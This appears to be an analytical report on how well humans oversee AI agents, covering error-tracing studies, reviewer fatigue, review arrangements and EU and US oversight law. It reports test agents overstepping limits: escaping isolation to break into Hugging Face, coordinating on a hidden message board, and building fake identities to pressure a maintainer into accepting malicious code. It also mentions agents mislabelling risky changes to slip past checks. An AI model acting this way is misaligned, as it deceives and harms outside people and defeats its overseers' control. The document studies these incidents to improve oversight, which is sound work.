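A reviewer who checks only the last step may miss where the error began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through. The failure usually became visible much later.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply. It was still waiting 81 turns later, when the run ended. A user asked to approve each step might well have accepted the message, which was an ordinary question to a colleague. To see the problem, the user would have had to remember that the agent had renamed the account and compare the recipient with the original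 request.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An attentive human reviewer might have helped by using that evidence, but would have had to find it among everything else the agents had written, without knowing that anything was wrong.

Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate the runs. It read each run in full and knew that the run had failed, two advantages that a live reviewer lacks. Human labels were available for 88 runs, and in 37 of these the model placed the origin of the error earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. The two labels have slightly different definitions, so not all 37 are necessarily human mistakes, but the result suggests that people tend to notice an error some time after it starts.

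### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. They first point to workload, because users must finish their own task while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and its developers mostly measure success by speed and completed tasks.

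Users respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the 39% of plans that users reject, because someone who has carefully corrected a plan may then approve commands without checking whether they depart from it.

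Under Bainbridge's irony of automation, the more people leave to an agent, the less able they become to judge its work. Auto mode may add to this problem. It prompts users less often, so they see few commands, but after repeated blocks it hands the decisions back to them. They then take over with little recent practice in reviewing, when the session is already going badly.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approval as a sign of good work and trains its models on it, the models could learn from tired users' approvals to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. Those summaries would make careful review even less likely.

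The first part of the argument has good support. Anthropic's testers and the Magentic-UI users both missed errors they could have found, and the testers missed more as prompts accumulated. The claim about lasting damage to people's abilities has weaker support. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from users' own accounts. A fall from 17% to 5% within a session could be temporary. Mackworth's clock-watchers, for example, recovered after a break. The feedback loop is a reasonable concern, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk, not as something anyone has measured.

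Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they come up. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This is a convincing argument that adapting will be difficult, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. The high rejection rate for plans may be an early form of adaptation, if users have learned where their attention makes the most difference.

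Mitchell and colleagues expect better displays and explanations to help but not to solve the problem, because explanations can increase trust without increasing understanding. The new Magentic-UI display similarly raised confidence but did not change the catch rate.

A third objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown future agents will be so reliable, and that training on human ratings depends on the same reviewers whose judgement is in doubt. But the objection has some force even if agents are imperfect, because review is worth less when harmful actions are rarer.

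### A maintainer refused an agent's code

In July 2026, a person stopped an AI agent that was trying to deceive people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

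In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

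The maintainer was in a much better position than someone answering approval prompts. The code stayed out of the project unless the maintainer accepted it, so waiting was safe, and the only urgency came from the agent's pressure. Maintainers know their own software and expect strangers to propose bad changes. Unlike a coding agent's user, they also have no unfinished task that depends on saying yes.

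One refusal doesn't establish how often maintainers would catch such an attempt. If they let through 5% of well-disguised malicious changes (an invented figure), an agent that approached 100 projects would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

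AISI's own staff took longer to notice the agents' unsanctioned activity, which began on 25 July. An automated alert about unusual data transfers reached the security team on 28 July. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing that monitored the test as it ran. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that relying on detection after an incident will not be enough.

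### OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to an attack

That same month, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the next day its staff found evidence connecting the agents to the break-in.

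That was nine days after the compromise began and a week after it ended. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data.

Hugging Face noticed its intrusion sooner, after at most about five days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, after the attackers had spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. An automated system that uses language models to sort security signals raised the alarm. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

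OpenAI staff had earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff shut down the service the agents had compromised, but testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board.

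The decision on 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Suspicious network activity is less surprising during a test of hacking skills, just as an apparent missile was less surprising to a Patriot crew in wartime. But the crew could have died if they had waited, while OpenAI would have lost only some testing time by pausing, so even a modest suspicion was a good reason to do so.

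Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Reading everything would not have been practical, because one person taking 30 seconds over each message or file would have needed about 583 hours. The three investigators used AI agents to analyse the records, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The AI agents doing the analysis made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

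A reviewer who could halt the test, however, would not have needed to read everything. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A random sample of five would have included at least one about the attack 99% of the time. The reviewer might not have understood the messages without context, but the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so the existence of the messages was reason enough to stop the test.

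## Which arrangements make human review more effective?

Most reviewers have a harder job than reading a handful of messages and stopping a test, and organisations have tried various ways to help them. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 methods for AI agents but give no figures for how many more errors each would help people catch. Most of the measured effects come from airports, hospitals and laboratories, so they are only a rough guide to how well people would review an agent's commands.

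### Planted test cases

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then finds out whether they caught it, and the airport can calculate a catch rate because it knows which X-rays had a threat added.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, move to other work or get more training. A planted command has to be harmless if someone approves it, like the text-only commands in Anthropic's experiment.

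Planted cases are a good way to measure review, but a precise estimate requires a fair number of them. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%.

Planting test cases among real ones may not improve review. When planted mammograms made up a small part of radiologists' workload, the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers. Planting more cases and giving feedback may work better. In laboratory searches, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*). Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did help, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare.

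The tests also have to resemble the errors agents really make. Someone who has practised on planted deletion commands may get better at noticing deletions but not stolen passwords. Mitchell and colleagues add that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start focusing on passing the tests once their scores count.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. Participants in these groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who got the suggestion and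 an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so customers may switch such features off if a product lets them.

Later work found a drawback to having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people rely less on the AI, but it may also make them more attached to their own first guess.

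Neither experiment involved an agent's commands, and nobody could write down a prior judgement for hundreds of prompts a day. Writing one down is more practical for a rare, large decision. Before an engineer sees the agent's plan for moving a database, they could write down which servers it should touch and whether it should delete anything. If they wrote that it should delete nothing, a plan that deletes something would contradict that expectation, much as the second display at Citigroup contradicted what the trader expected.

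### Independent information and the authority to use it

In theory, giving reviewers better evidence raises the catch rate without adding false stops. The air defence and nuclear warning cases support this, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. For someone reviewing an agent's work, independent information could come from the servers' error logs or the storage system's list of changed files, but not from the agent's own summary.

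Reviewers need more than access to accurate information, since the students had accurate gauges and ignored them. NORAD's officers compared their sources as a daily routine. A review screen could make a similar comparison by showing the agent's account next to the real state of the system and marking every difference.

Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they find. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to overrule a machine because they fear the consequences if the machine is right. As an example of reviewers without enough authority, it cites the algorithm that the British exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

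A crew member may have the same difficulty with a captain, as on the Gettysburg. Airlines respond with crew resource management, which trains junior staff to speak up and senior staff to listen. Hospitals have copied it. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014) combined studies of such training in acute care and found large improvements in knowledge and behaviour, but only a small change in attitudes. They had too little evidence to tell whether patients did better.

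That is moderately encouraging for a company whose junior engineers supervise agents. The training shows people how to object, but they also need an employer who won't punish them for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit if the work is approved.

### Fewer decisions and shorter shifts

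Claude Code's users are more critical of whole plans than of single commands. Dutch intensive care doctors prescribed 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after their hospitals switched off the less important alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues propose having an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Reviewers can then see more easily how one change affects another, but in a large batch they can miss a bad line among hundreds of good ones. Batching also delays the check until the agent has finished, so the agent should work on a copy until somebody accepts the changes.

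The evidence for breaks is old but fairly good. People who watched a clock in Mackworth's experiments recovered fully after half an hour off. European aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. The right limit for someone reading commands could be longer or shorter, and a company could find its own by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a session. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as many. That takes less work than planting errors, but reviewers may also speed up because they have gained experience.

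### A rule for placing the person

These arrangements help much less when a reviewer has two seconds than when they have time to think. Deciding where to place the reviewer therefore comes before improving the screen or the training, and that decision depends mainly on how much time is available and whether anyone can undo the action.

- **The action can be undone.** The agent goes ahead, and people audit a sample afterwards. This works only if somebody would discover a mistake while it can still be reversed.
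- **The action can't be undone, but waiting is safe and the decision is rare.** A person approves it beforehand, with enough time to check it properly.
- **Harm would spread faster than a person can react.** An automatic limit or pause acts first, and a person decides whether to restart.

A safeguard that relies on a human reviewer has to allow for the reaction time of a slow reviewer on a bad day, because one designed for the average reaction time fails whenever the reviewer is slower than that.

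If an irreversible action happens too often for a reviewer to approve each one carefully, the organisation can take away the agent's permission to do it or make the action reversible. For example, deleted files can go to a folder that empties after 30 days.

A missile defence crew has a worse problem, because both firing and waiting may kill people. The crew's case requires people to make most of the decision in advance by writing the rules for automatic fire. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues for this in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. If they can tell from a van's movements and timing whether it is dangerous, he argues, a model can in principle do the same. If the situation is too new for the model, there is little reason to expect that a stressed person with seconds to decide would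 do better. How to weigh missed threats against dead civilians is a matter of policy, and Santoro thinks commanders should settle it before the fighting starts. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

The argument is strong when, as Santoro specifies, the person knows no more than the machine, and weaker when the person has another source of information. The Raytheon employee who shouted at soldiers not to shoot, for example, knew something that their screens didn't show. The Patriot rules that matched a Tornado were also written in advance, so such rules need the same testing as people do, including tests on friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

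### An agent that makes 1,000 changes an hour

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers around the clock and makes 1,000 changes an hour, or 24,000 a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 200 hours a day, the work of 25 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. The table shows the rule applied instead. All the quantities are invented.

| Kind of change | Number per day | Who or what acts first | What the person does each day | Time |
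|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to test servers | 19,200 | The agent | Audits 20 at random | 30 minutes |
| Settings on live servers, with the old version saved | 4,560 | The agent, with automatic rollback if errors rise | Audits 40 at random | 80 minutes |
| Restarts and changes to network traffic | 228 | An automatic limit of 5% of servers at a time, with a pause if errors rise | Decides on 4 restarts after a pause | 40 minutes |
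| Permanent deletions and new access rights | 12 | The person | Approves or rejects all 12 | 120 minutes |
| Changes to backups, limits or monitoring | 0 | A hard stop | Makes any such change personally | Not counted |
| Planted tests among the approvals | 5 | The person | Approves or rejects all 5 | 50 minutes |

The reviewer handles 81 items in five hours and 20 minutes, which leaves time in an eight-hour shift for breaks and for following up problems. Each approval gets ten minutes. Requests that arrive at night wait until morning, and a paused change leaves the servers on their last working version. If requests for approval pile up, the agent should stop making them so that the reviewer doesn't rush.

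If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the twelve approvals cost about $120 a day, or $10 each. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of those. Ignoring the cost of false stops, approval is worthwhile if a harmful request would cost more than $10,000. Losing customers' data could easily cost that much. Ten minutes spent reviewing a change to a test server would almost certainly be wasted.

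The audits are good at finding repeated mistakes but poor at finding single ones. A given bad setting on a live server has less than a 1% chance of being in that day's sample, so the company depends on automatic rollback to catch it. If the agent gets 1% of these settings wrong in a way that doesn't raise errors, and the reviewer recognises 54% of the wrong ones they see, as the Magentic-UI users did, the chance of finding at least one is about two-thirds after five days of audits and nearly 90% after ten. The company should therefore keep old versions for weeks. Even that may be too short, because the reviewer has less time for each setting and sees far fewer errors than the Magentic-UI users did, and so may recognise a smaller share of them.

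The other rows depend on the fifth because a deletion is reversible only while a backup exists. An agent that could remove backups could turn a harmless change into a permanent one. Software outside the agent's control also has to categorize the changes, because the agent could otherwise label a risky change as routine or split it into smaller ones.

Auditing afterwards suits servers because software faults often show up quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) contrasts servers with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and with long-term planning, where early errors compound and nobody can be certain which plan was best. Auditing afterwards is less useful in those fields because a mistake may stay hidden until it is too late to undo.

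### Objections to moving people out of the fast loop

*Automatic checks can have the same weaknesses as the agent they check.* An attack that fools one language model may also fool the model that screens it. In the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

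Adding a person gives limited extra protection, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that its classifier missed. It's better to add a different kind of check, such as a cap on how many servers can change at once. The cap applies whatever the reason for the change, so a clever explanation can't get around it. But such limits are triggered only by what they measure. An agent that secretly copied customer data might never raise the error rate, so the company would have to prevent that by restricting what the agent can read and where it can send data.

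*People who stop reviewing lose practice.* Bainbridge's argument applies here, and the Polish colonoscopy results suggest that the loss can be quick. Someone who sees four pauses a day may not know the servers well enough to decide whether to restart them. But clicking through thousands of prompts is also poor practice for running servers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The company could have its engineers make some changes by hand each week and rehearse restarts on a test system. It is unclear how much practice is enough, so the company should test its engineers' recovery skills as well as their reviewing.

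*A pause can do harm.* Waymo's stalled cars blocked an ambulance, and a server that pauses during an urgent security update stays open to attack. The five-second pause in the 2010 crash was short enough to avoid most such harm, but other pauses have to last until someone understands the fault. The rule works only where engineers have built and tested a safe state. They should also test what happens when hundreds of pauses happen at once. A partial pause is often safer than a full one. For example, the agent can stop making new changes while the servers keep running and security updates continue under a separate limit.

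*Some decisions call for a person, however few errors that person catches.* Many people think a human should decide whether to imprison or kill someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Accuracy figures can't refute this view, because the person affected may be owed a hearing from somebody who can understand their reasons, make an exception and answer for the result.

An approval button is not enough to satisfy the moral case for having a person review decisions. Someone who accepts a target in ten seconds on the machine's evidence gives it very little moral consideration. If that case is sound and the system is too fast for the reviewer to deliberate, this is a reason against using the system for that decision. Santoro replies that responsibility can extend to the engineers, buyers and commanders behind a system, with different penalties for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate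 wrongdoing. That would help to prevent scapegoating, but the person affected would still have no one to hear them.

### Do any legal duties require measuring reviewers?

The most detailed general duty is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. Providers must also enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias.

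When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The checks need to be separate because a second person adds little if they just look at the first one's answer.

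None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. The company in the server example might never have to comply, because an agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

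Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 implies some assessment of oversight measures, though it doesn't tell anyone to measure a reviewer's catch rate. They reason that the article's demand for effective oversight would mean nothing if nobody checked whether the measures worked. They see a considerable risk that providers will simply tell reviewers that automation bias exists. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since teaching people about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's follow-up experiment.

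The duty also falls partly on the wrong party, because providers control the screen and the instructions but not workload and shifts, which the organisation using the system controls. Under Article 26, that organisation must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias.

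American weapons policy is less specific. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* dates from 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum in June reportedly ordered another update, so the wording may have changed. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

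The Department of Defense requires evidence that the weapon system performs well under realistic conditions. A realistic test of a Patriot battery would include its crew, and the Army's 2006 test exposed mistaken shots at friendly aircraft. But testers can meet this requirement without measuring how many of the software's mistakes the crew would catch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal obligation. The law would still leave "appropriate" undefined.

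Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objected to this kind of rule before either text took its present form. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people can't do the job the policies give them. He also found that promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors and agencies to avoid blame. None of the policies required anyone to test people and the algorithm together.

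Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to support its plan for human oversight with evidence. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead, and monitoring would continue afterwards. This process is slow, and it suits a benefits agency better than a company that updates its agent every month. The company could still adopt the main requirement, which is to test the reviewer and the machine together before relying on them.

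Planted cases would also solve a problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. A court can rarely tell whether automation bias caused a single bad decision, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention. A year of planted cases would give those experts many decisions by the same reviewer on the same system, all with known right answers.
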